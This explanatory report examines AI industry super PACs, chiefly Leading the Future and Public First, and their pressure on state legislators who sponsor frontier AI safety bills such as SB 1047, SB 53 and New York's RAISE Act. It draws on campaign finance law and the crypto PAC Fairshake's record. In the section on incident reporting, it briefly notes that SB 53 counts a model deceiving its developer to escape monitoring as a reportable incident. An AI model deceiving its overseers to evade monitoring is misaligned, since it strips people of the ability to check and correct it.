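# AI industry super PACs and the state legislators who sponsor frontier AI safety bills

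## State AI safety laws and the rules for super PACs

A frontier AI safety bill puts duties on developers of the most capable AI models to reduce catastrophic risk, such as a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that a model helped build. State legislators wrote the best-known of these bills in the United States. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

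In August 2025, while the RAISE Act was still awaiting signature, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers want one national AI rulebook in place of state laws. Its leaders soon named Bores as their first target. Rival committees, partly funded by the AI developer Anthropic, formed to defend such legislators. Companies funding either side have a stake in the outcome because the disputed rules would apply to them. The cases of 2025 and 2026 are evidence on whether this electoral pressure has made states less able to pass rules on catastrophic AI risk.

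### What the bills require

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all require developers of large AI models to write down how they test for and guard against catastrophic harm, publish a redacted version of that document, and report safety incidents to the state. The requirements apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bills differ on whether a developer may release a dangerous model, who checks the developer's work, and the penalties for violations.

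SB 1047 was the most demanding bill. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down a model and every copy under its control before starting to train it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have examined the developer every year from 2026, and a senior officer would have signed a yearly statement of compliance. Companies that rent out computing power would also have had to identify customers buying enough of it to train a covered model.

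In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the size threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public false confidence. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. Supporters thought delay was the greater danger. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups behind the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release.

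The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 kept the ban on release but dropped the yearly audit and the shutdown requirement. That version, which appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to review their safety protocols every year and to keep test results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Hochul signed the act with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026).

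SB 53 relies on disclosure. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it, so the state can hold the company to its own framework. With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. The act does not forbid the release of any model. Newsom signed SB 53 even though it kept the size threshold he had criticised a year earlier.

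| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or an expensive fine-tune of such a model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a smaller model trained from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers | Any developer of a covered model | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Basic duties for all; full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
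| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
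| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation |

The fines differ widely for models that are expensive to train. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047 and $10 million under the RAISE Act as first passed. Under SB 53, it is $1 million. However, SB 1047 reserved its percentage-based fines for violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while under SB 53 the state can fine a developer for failing to file a report.

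What counts as an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Under the RAISE Act as first passed, developers had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, they must report theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 also names one case that New York's list did not, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

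### Why states acted, and what preemption means

Congress had not enacted comparable duties when these bills went through their legislatures. Even when he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom said California had a role and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". The federal work he cited was guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. Large states also have unusual reach over this industry. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, and the RAISE Act applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a developer could not avoid it by basing its offices elsewhere.

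Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can use it to replace state rules with a national standard, or to remove them and put little or nothing in their place. Much of the dispute between the two AI networks is about which of these Congress should do. According to its text in AGORA, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a developer may meet the act's incident-reporting duties through a federal scheme that the state has found at least substantially equivalent. The act also preempts local law, barring California's cities and counties from enforcing any rules they adopted after the start of 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

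### Super PACs and the ban on coordination

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with any campaign. This spending is known as independent expenditures. These rules resulted from two court rulings in early 2010.

In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban on independent election spending by corporations and unions, but left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, the Court reasoned that government may limit gifts to candidates because they can buy promises, but that spending a candidate does not control carries less of that danger. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court held that if independent spending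 cannot corrupt, neither can donations to a group that only spends independently. The court therefore threw out the contribution limits for such groups, according to the FEC. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* explains that super PACs may now take unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees.

Both rulings treat corruption as a bargain between a spender and a candidate. But legislators can drop or weaken a bill simply because they fear opposition at an election. This deterrence requires no bargain or contact, so the ban on coordination does nothing to prevent it.

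The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test for whether an ad is coordinated with a campaign. First, someone other than the campaign must pay for the ad. Second, its content must fall into a listed category, such as a public message that names a House candidate and runs in the candidate's district within 90 days of an election. Third, conduct must link the spender to the campaign, such as a request from the candidate, a substantial discussion of campaign needs, or inside information that reaches the spender through a shared consultant. An ad that meets all three parts counts as a contribution to the candidate and is subject to the usual limits and prohibitions.

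The coordination rules have wide exceptions. Using information from a public website generally does not count as coordination, so campaigns post messages there that they would like outside groups to repeat. The Campaign Legal Center (2023), a nonprofit that argues for stricter rules, lists this practice, called redboxing, among the major types of coordination. A candidate may also answer an outside group's questions about policy, as long as the answer does not include information about campaign plans or needs. A super PAC can therefore ask every candidate in a race for their position on state AI laws before it chooses a side.

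In June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down limits on how much parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports. The ruling left other restrictions on coordinated spending in place, according to the law firm Akin's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*, so it did not free super PACs to coordinate their spending with candidates.

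### What the public can see, and when

Federal law requires super PACs to disclose their ads sooner than their donors. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must report its spending within 48 hours once its total for a given race reaches $10,000, or within 24 hours once it reaches $1,000 in the last 20 days before the election. The deadline is counted from when the ad reaches the public. Spending for a candidate and spending against that candidate's opponent count towards the same total. Committees disclose donors later, in monthly or quarterly reports. These must itemise anyone who gave more than $200, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal statutes. Voters can therefore learn within two days that a super PAC has bought ads against a candidate, but may not learn who supplied the latest money until after the election.

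A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may do some political work and does not have to disclose its donors. Campaigning cannot be its primary activity, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), but PBS's *The Rules That Govern 501(c)(4)s* reports that regulators never defined how to measure this. They are unlikely to do so soon because Congress has used a spending provision to bar the IRS from revising its guidance on the question, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s*. A 501(c)(4) must still report its independent expenditures to the FEC, but if it gives to a super PAC, the public record usually shows only the nonprofit's name, not its donors. AI companies and investors can use either kind of group, and a company's own announcement may be the only public record of its donation to a 501(c)(4).

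The FEC could not enforce federal campaign finance law at any time during these cases. It needs four of its six commissioners to pursue penalties or issue advisory opinions. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by 7 December 2026, when the Senate was about to vote on two nominees, the agency had been short of that number for 19 months. More than 300 enforcement matters had piled up. Staff kept publishing financial reports, so figures for federal races exist, but the agency could not rule on whether a committee had broken the law. A similar shortage of commissioners helped bring about super PACs. SpeechNow asked the FEC for an opinion on its plans in 2007, but by the time the draft was ready, the FEC had only two commissioners and could not answer. The group then went to court.

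State law governs campaign finance in state races. In an older survey of disclosure by party committees, the Center for Public Integrity explains that spending on candidates for Congress is reported to the FEC, while state agencies usually collect reports only on non-federal races. It found federal law generally more demanding. The Coalition for Integrity's *State Campaign Finance Index 2022* (2022) compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia and found wide disparities and significant deficiencies. Austin Graham of the Campaign Legal Center told Sludge (2020) that some federal groups active in state races do not meet a state's definition of a political committee, and so escape the disclosure rules that bind committees registered there. Anyone who wants a network's total across several states has to combine figures from several databases with different deadlines and definitions.

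### Three ways to press a state legislator

An outside group can oppose a sponsor's re-election, threatening the legislator's ability to keep writing bills. In a low-turnout primary, a modest sum may have a large effect. Such opposition matters little to a legislator who has a safe district or is not running again.

A group can instead wait until the sponsor runs for Congress or governor. The candidate then needs the support of many voters who have never had the chance to vote for them, and advertising is expensive. Defeating the sponsor doesn't change the state law, but ambitious colleagues can see that a similar bill might hurt their own chances. In California, term limits force legislators out of the statehouse, so anyone who wants a long political career must eventually run for another office.

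A group can also help friendly candidates win open seats instead of attacking the sponsors of AI bills. This can change the votes in a committee or on the floor, so a sponsor who keeps their seat may still lose the majority they need to pass a bill.

Spending against a sponsor who runs for Congress appears in federal filings within days, while states hold the records of spending in state legislative races. The best-documented cases are therefore likely to be congressional races, and finding few records of spending in a state race is weak evidence that little was spent.

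### What would keep states a workable venue

States can still regulate catastrophic AI risk if legislators are willing to sponsor bills, chambers and governors are willing to approve them, and the federal government does not override the resulting laws. Willingness to sponsor is the hardest of these conditions to observe, because a legislator who privately decides against a bill leaves no record. If new sponsors come forward after a super PAC's well-publicised attack on a sponsor, that is evidence against deterrence. A fall in the number of bills would suggest deterrence, but legislators also hold back because a neighbouring state has already acted or because they expect Congress to act.

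Any measure of super PACs' effect on a bill's passage has to account for the bill's content, since a legislature can pass a bill after removing most of its duties. Much of the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 can be explained without super PACs. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 almost a year before Leading the Future existed, and the findings in SB 53 cite the recommendations of a state working group on frontier models. Lobbying also works without an election. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors presented the RAISE Act as a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Attributing a weaker bill to electoral pressure requires evidence that legislators or a governor changed course because of that pressure.

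Whether state AI safety laws survive depends on Congress and the federal courts, where the laws' state sponsors have no vote. Even if a super PAC network doesn't defeat any of these sponsors, it could still prevail by helping to elect a Congress that preempts their laws.

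## The crypto industry's Fairshake and how an electoral threat works

Leading the Future's founders copied a method that cryptocurrency companies had already tried on Congress through their super PAC, Fairshake, which spent heavily in 2024. *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (Moore, 2026) reports that the AI network has since adopted Fairshake's use of candidate scorecards and separate affiliates for each party, and that it shares some of Fairshake's staff. Fairshake has now been active in two federal elections, so there is a record of what its spending achieved and how members of Congress responded.

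### Fairshake in 2024

Fairshake's largest donors are the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is also a main funder of Leading the Future. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $133 million on independent expenditures in the 2024 cycle. According to Moore, this was a record for an industry-funded group.

Fairshake's first big attack came in the primary for California's open Senate seat. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic House member and former student of Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of crypto's main critics in Congress. Porter finished third, and only the top two candidates advanced. In the autumn the network spent $40.1 million in Ohio to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake took credit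 almost at once, announcing that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." But Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, and Brown lost by less than four, so Brown would have been in danger even without the crypto money.

The ads did not tell voters what the sponsors wanted. Moore found that the affiliates' ads did not mention crypto, and Semafor's *The year tech started losing* observes that the industry's ads do not try to sell voters on it. An outside group is more effective when its ads focus on whatever subject most hurts or helps a candidate. The threat is aimed at members of Congress, who can learn who paid for the ads from campaign finance filings and the press.

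The Senate race in Michigan shows how candidates may adjust their positions in advance. The Republican Mike Rogers said in 2017 that he was "not a big fan of Bitcoin" and tied it to organised crime, but he had changed his stance by 2024. Molly White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, suggests that Rogers may have hoped to attract the industry's money, though this is a guess about his motive. Fairshake instead spent over $10 million supporting his Democratic opponent, Elissa Slotkin, who won. Because both candidates were friendly to crypto, the industry had little to lose whoever won.

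Fairshake later claimed that its candidates had won 91% of their 2024 races. This win rate is weak evidence that the money had an effect, because a group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), forecasts had given at least a three-in-four chance of winning to 82% of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase launched.

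### What Congress did next

In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens that hold a fixed value against the dollar. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, credit the industry with helping to elect dozens of the lawmakers who passed it. Two of the law's supporters in the House, Randy Fine and Jimmy Patronis of Florida, had won special elections that spring with over $2 million in help from crypto super PACs. But both are Republicans and would probably have voted for a bill that Trump wanted even without that help. The 2024 election also gave Republicans the White House and the Senate, so it is hard to separate Fairshake's effect on the law from the effect of those victories.

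The industry cared more about a second law, the Clarity Act, which would move most digital tokens from the Securities and Exchange Commission to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a lighter regulator. The bill passed the Senate Banking Committee by 15 votes to 9 in May 2026, but in September the full Senate voted against advancing it because of opposition from Democrats, some of whom objected to the Trump family's crypto businesses. The election was two months away, and crypto super PACs had raised about $260 million for it, according to Grigera Naón (2026), *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. The bill's failure at that point suggests that fear of Fairshake alone cannot settle a vote in Congress.

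### The 2026 midterms

Brown ran again in 2026, in a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat. Crypto super PACs spent $64 million to stop him, more than the industry had ever spent on one race, and Brown won. National conditions favoured him this time, since Democrats took control of Congress on the same night. Neither Ohio result shows how much difference the money made, but after the second, the industry could no longer cite Brown as its best example of a career it had ended.

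A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how safe they had looked beforehand. White is a critic of the industry, but the method is transparent. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. These total 84 wins in 92 races, slightly different from the spokesman's count. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million on candidates who lost.

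The industry did better in primaries than in the general election. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. In a Texas primary between two sitting Democrats, Fairshake's Democratic affiliate spent nearly $5 million supporting Christian Menefee, who beat the long-serving Al Green. Some expensive efforts failed, including $10.3 million spent against Juliana Stratton, who went on to win the Illinois Senate seat. Fairshake's preferred candidates lost three of four competitive general elections. The exception was Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million opposing the independent Dan Osborn and supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, who had voted for the Clarity Act.

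White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that they now have much less reason to be afraid. That may be right, but it won't be clear until the next Congress. Members saw Brown win, but they also saw $64 million spent against him, and few could count on surviving that in a worse year for their party.

### The iceberg model

Counting wins misses any legislator who gave in before the election. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) presents a formal model of this hidden influence to explain why industries appear to get so much from politicians for so little money. The US sugar programme, for example, was worth over $1 billion to sugar producers in 1998, while the industry's political committees and other donors gave $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle.

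Earlier models treated a contribution as a trade between a donor and the candidate who receives it. Chamon and Kaplan let the donor's offer to one candidate depend on what the opponent does as well. Two candidates, A and B, compete for a seat, and an interest group wants a policy that voters dislike. Candidate A wins if

b + ε + W(τ_A) − W(τ_B) + m_A − m_B > 0

Here b is the voters' average lean towards A, and ε is a random shock. τ is how far a candidate supports the group's policy, and W(τ) is the resulting change in the candidate's appeal, which is zero for no support and negative otherwise. m is the money the group gives each candidate, up to a maximum of M.

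Suppose A refuses to support the policy. A keeps the votes that the policy would have cost, but the group gives M to B. A therefore does better by agreeing as long as

−W(τ_A) ≤ M + m_A − m_B

The left side is the support A loses among voters by adopting the policy. On the right side, the threatened amount M counts exactly as much as money the group hands over. Chamon and Kaplan give the example of a group that pays the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give the opponent $10,000 if the candidate refuses. The stronger candidate will provide as much support as $12,000 would have bought in a simple trade. The weaker candidate faces the same threat but will provide only $8,000 worth of support, because the rival receives $2,000. The group gets $20,000 worth of support in total, but only the $2,000 payment appears in the public record.

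In a close race, the group may not need to spend anything. Both candidates support the policy because each fears being the only one to refuse. Neither gains an advantage, and their chances of winning are the same as if both had refused. The group pays only in lopsided races, where it cares mostly about the likely winner and has little reason to threaten the likely loser.

Chamon and Kaplan tested the model's predictions against contributions to US House candidates from 1984 to 1990, focusing on political committees that gave substantial sums to both parties, as industry groups tend to. If contributions were simple trades, these committees should often give to both candidates in a close race. They almost never did. Even in races where the winner got 51% of the vote or less, only 7.4% of the committees' money went to races in which the same committee gave to both candidates. The committees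 also gave more to candidates who won by wide margins than to candidates in close races. This evidence fits the model, but a committee that simply preferred one candidate would also give to only one side. Chamon and Kaplan concede that explicit threats are hard to document.

Fairshake behaves partly as Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts. Its small gifts to 74 candidates who were favourites to win look like the payments the model describes. Its spending in Ohio does not fit, because a group never has to carry out a threat that works. Chamon and Kaplan even expected that the end of spending limits in 2010 might lead large groups to spend less. The most likely explanation is that their model assumes the threat is credible. A new group has no reputation, so it has to attack someone before others believe it will attack them. If so, Fairshake spent $40.1 million against Brown in 2024 as much to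 warn the rest of the Senate as to influence the Ohio race.

Chamon and Kaplan's model also leaves out primaries, where many state legislators face their only serious contest, and includes only one interest group. If a second group would give D to a candidate whom the first attacks, the threat shrinks from M to M − D, and a defender who matched every dollar would cancel it. This extension is not in their paper, and it assumes that defensive spending works as well as attack spending. Public First's promise to defend a legislator could therefore weaken the threat even if the group never runs an ad, provided the legislator believes the promise.

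### Evidence on votes

A threat to fund an opponent is frightening only if the money can move votes. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) is the broadest study of television, covering more than 4,500 general election races between 2000 and 2018. Campaigns buy more ads where they expect to do well, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The study instead compares neighbouring counties in the same state that lie on opposite sides of a television market boundary, because they have similar voters but see different numbers of ads. It also analyses all counties, adjusting for each county's usual vote and each state's trends.

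| Office | Gain in vote share from a 100-ad advantage (percentage points) | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | $365 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | $125 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 | |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | |

Campaign ads have small effects in every race, but an ad in a race for state treasurer shifts over ten times as large a share of the vote as an ad in a presidential race. Sides and colleagues attribute this to voters knowing less about candidates for lesser offices, which leaves them with weaker opinions that an ad can change more easily. They found less evidence that ads work by bringing one party's supporters to the polls.

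At $200 a vote, Fairshake's $40.1 million in Ohio would have won about 200,000 votes in 2024, close to Moreno's winning margin of about 206,000. This estimate is generous to Fairshake because it treats all the money as television advertising and assumes that Brown's side did not respond with its own ads. The two sides in a race usually match each other's advertising, and additional ads appear to win fewer votes when advertising is already very heavy. Still, Fairshake's claim to have made a difference in 2024 does not seem absurd.

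Joshua Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, that compared voters contacted by campaigns with voters left alone. The average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Contact months before an election sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before polling day. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and doorstep conversations, with less evidence on television, so the results do not directly contradict the television study. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party label.

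An outside group should thus get the most for its money in a primary for an office that voters know little about. Many state legislative contests fit that description, but neither study shows how large the effect would be in them. The television study includes no state legislative races, and a television market usually covers many districts, so much of an ad's audience could not vote in the race.

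### Evidence on state elections and state policy

*Citizens United* provides a better test of the effects of outside money in the states. Before the 2010 ruling, about half the states banned corporations from spending independently on elections. The ruling ended all those bans at once, so researchers can compare these states with the ones that had no ban.

Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, found that the Citizens United ruling raised Republicans' chance of winning a state house seat by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 10 or more in several states. *After Citizens United* (2020) made a similar comparison that also covered limits on donations to outside groups, and it too found more Republican victories. These effects are large compared with the fractions of a point in the television study, but that study measured something different. A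 small shift in votes can produce a larger shift in the chance of winning a close seat, and unlimited money may also affect who decides to run.

Gilens, Patterson and Haines studied the laws that states adopted, which bear more directly on deterrence than election results do. They found that states whose bans had fallen adopted more corporate-friendly policies than they otherwise would have. They estimated what would have happened without the ruling by using states that had never had a ban as a comparison. Policies that mattered little to corporations did not shift in the same way, which makes it less likely that the affected states were just becoming more conservative.

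This is the best evidence that outside spending can change state law, but it does not show how. New legislators may have replaced the old ones, or the old ones may have changed their votes to avoid an attack. The policies in the study also mattered to businesses broadly, and no rich industry group opposed them. AI companies are divided over safety laws, so their money could have a smaller effect on a frontier AI safety bill.

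### A worked example

This example uses invented dollar figures to show what a legislator's fear should depend on. If a super PAC had $100 million and spent $8 million on each target, it could afford 12 races. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, so each would have about a 1 in 600 chance of being a target if the group chose at random.

No group would choose its targets at random. Suppose that only 30 legislators in the country sponsor serious frontier AI safety bills and that the group picks all 12 of its targets from among them. Each sponsor's risk of being attacked rises to 12 in 30, or 40%. If an attack lowers the target's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, each sponsor's expected loss is 40% of 10, or 4 percentage points.

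| Case | Chance of an attack | Damage if attacked (points) | Expected loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 0.16% | 10 | 0.016 |
| Sponsors only | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Sponsors only, counter-spending likely | 40% | 6 | 2.4 |
| The same, and the attack brings helpful publicity | 40% | 3 | 1.2 |

In the third case, a rival group defends the target four times out of five and halves the damage when it does, which reduces the average damage to 6 points. In the fourth, news coverage of the attack offsets another 3 points by making the candidate better known and attracting donations. With slightly more publicity or a stronger defence, the expected loss would fall to zero and a sponsor might welcome an attack.

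The value of publicity is the most uncertain number here. Targets in the 2026 House primaries often campaigned on a super PAC's attacks on them, with mixed results, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers*. Representative Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, told Axios that this moved few voters. Lang and Price, however, report that some progressive candidates successfully attacked opponents over their ties to crypto. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin argued a backlash had lifted Alex Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress, but Calvin was on Bores's side of the dispute. Publicity also has a downside for other legislators, who learn of an attack they might otherwise have missed.

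A sponsor's expected loss depends as much on the number of sponsors as on the damage to those targeted. If 120 legislators sponsored such bills instead of 30, the same budget could target only one in ten, and the expected loss without any defence would fall from 4 points to 1. Early sponsors therefore run the greatest risk. A group that wants to stop these bills has good reason to target the first few, so as to deter others before sponsorship becomes common.

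The cost of a race can change the result more than any of these factors. Eight million dollars is plausible for a major congressional primary, but most state legislators will never run in one, and a state legislative seat costs far less to contest. At $400,000 a race, $100 million would pay for campaigns against 250 candidates, enough to oppose all 30 sponsors and most of their co-sponsors.

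## The two networks of AI super PACs

By the end of June 2026, Leading the Future and Public First had each raised at least $75 million. Each network has a central body that funds one super PAC for Democratic races and another for Republican races. The networks differ in how much the public can learn about their donors and in what they want Congress to enact before it overrides state AI laws.

### Leading the Future

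When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would put $100 million towards AI-friendly politicians in both parties and side with the White House AI adviser David Sacks, who took the industry's view of regulation. Two political consultants run it. Zac Moffatt co-founded the Republican firm Targeted Victory and was a top adviser to Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and is also a spokesman for Fairshake, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

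Leading the Future is a super PAC that leaves most of the advertising to its affiliates. It had paid out about $52 million by November 2026, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Of this, $20 million went to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which addresses Republicans. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) led by Nathan Leamer, a former vice-president at Targeted Victory. It uses ads to ask Congress for a national standard and a questionnaire to ask candidates for their views on AI policy.

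Nearly all the money in the federal filings came from two sources. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million. The firm is an OpenAI investor.

The firm's gifts are hard to separate from its founders'. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter lists a $25 million contribution on 11 February from a16z Capital Management, one of the firm's companies, and attributes half to Andreessen and half to Horowitz. News stories can therefore report the same money as one company donation or two personal ones. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) names the Palantir co-founder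 Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity among the other donors.

Leading the Future gives totals much higher than $75 million. It told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and by April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million for the whole network, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Part of the gap is probably money that donors had promised but not yet given. Some of the money may also have gone to Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

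Koltai attributes the $125 million figure to federal filings, but it is hard to reconcile with the network's bank balances. If Leading the Future had received $125 million and paid out $52 million, it would have had about $73 million left. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the entire network had only $34 million in late October. The lower figure of $75 million fits that balance much better.

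The network's published mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China take the lead in AI or make AI's benefits harder to deliver. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that the network also promises to oppose "those who support that agenda". Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios they would judge candidates on "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI". Vlasto described that framework to CNBC as "broad, national, consistent".

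These statements explain where the rules should apply but give little detail on what the rules should require. Build American AI has been a little more specific about audits of frontier models, which SB 1047 would have made compulsory. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, it called third-party audits important if professionals carry them out properly. It warned that audits could become politicised, or fail if run through bureaucracies without enough AI expertise.

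Most of the network's work is in congressional races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states. In April 2026, Moffatt presented these endorsements as support for legislators who would help states play a "critical role" in AI policy. The endorsements help friendly candidates instead of attacking the sponsors of AI bills. The network also sent $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida in early 2026.

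### Greg Brockman's gifts and OpenAI's position

OpenAI says it has no connection to Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, the company said it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and had no employee-funded PAC. It said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," it wrote.

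The federal filings support the company's account of the super PAC, since the $25 million came from the Brockmans. OpenAI's part in setting up the network is less clear. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, was among those who advised on creating it. People in AI policy circles also believe that Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI said that the founders had consulted Lehane in 2025 but that he was not currently involved.

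Transformer also obtained text messages from Leamer, who runs Build American AI. In May 2026 he wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in response that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

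Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president, although people would not usually call a married couple "corporate funders". Outsiders cannot check because Build American AI keeps its donors private. Leamer said that Leading the Future funds his group, so some of the Brockmans' money could have reached it without a direct donation.

OpenAI's staff objected to the connection. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, one of them told Transformer, and the June statement followed. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the Brockmans had promised $50 million. At the end of September, The New York Times reported that they would not give the second half. Brockman told staff that the donation had become "so much of a distraction",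 according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from employees for the reversal. Leading the Future declined to comment to Reuters on the reported withdrawal.

A spokesman for Public First told The Intercept that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away". That overstates the evidence, which shows only one couple, the Brockmans, declining to give more. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had already given twice as much as they had.

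### Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead Public First, which they announced in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Like Build American AI, its main organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4). It funds the bipartisan Public First PAC, the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and the Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans.

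Koltai's review of federal filings found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. Voters can trace that $24.3 million to the nonprofit but not to the nonprofit's donors.

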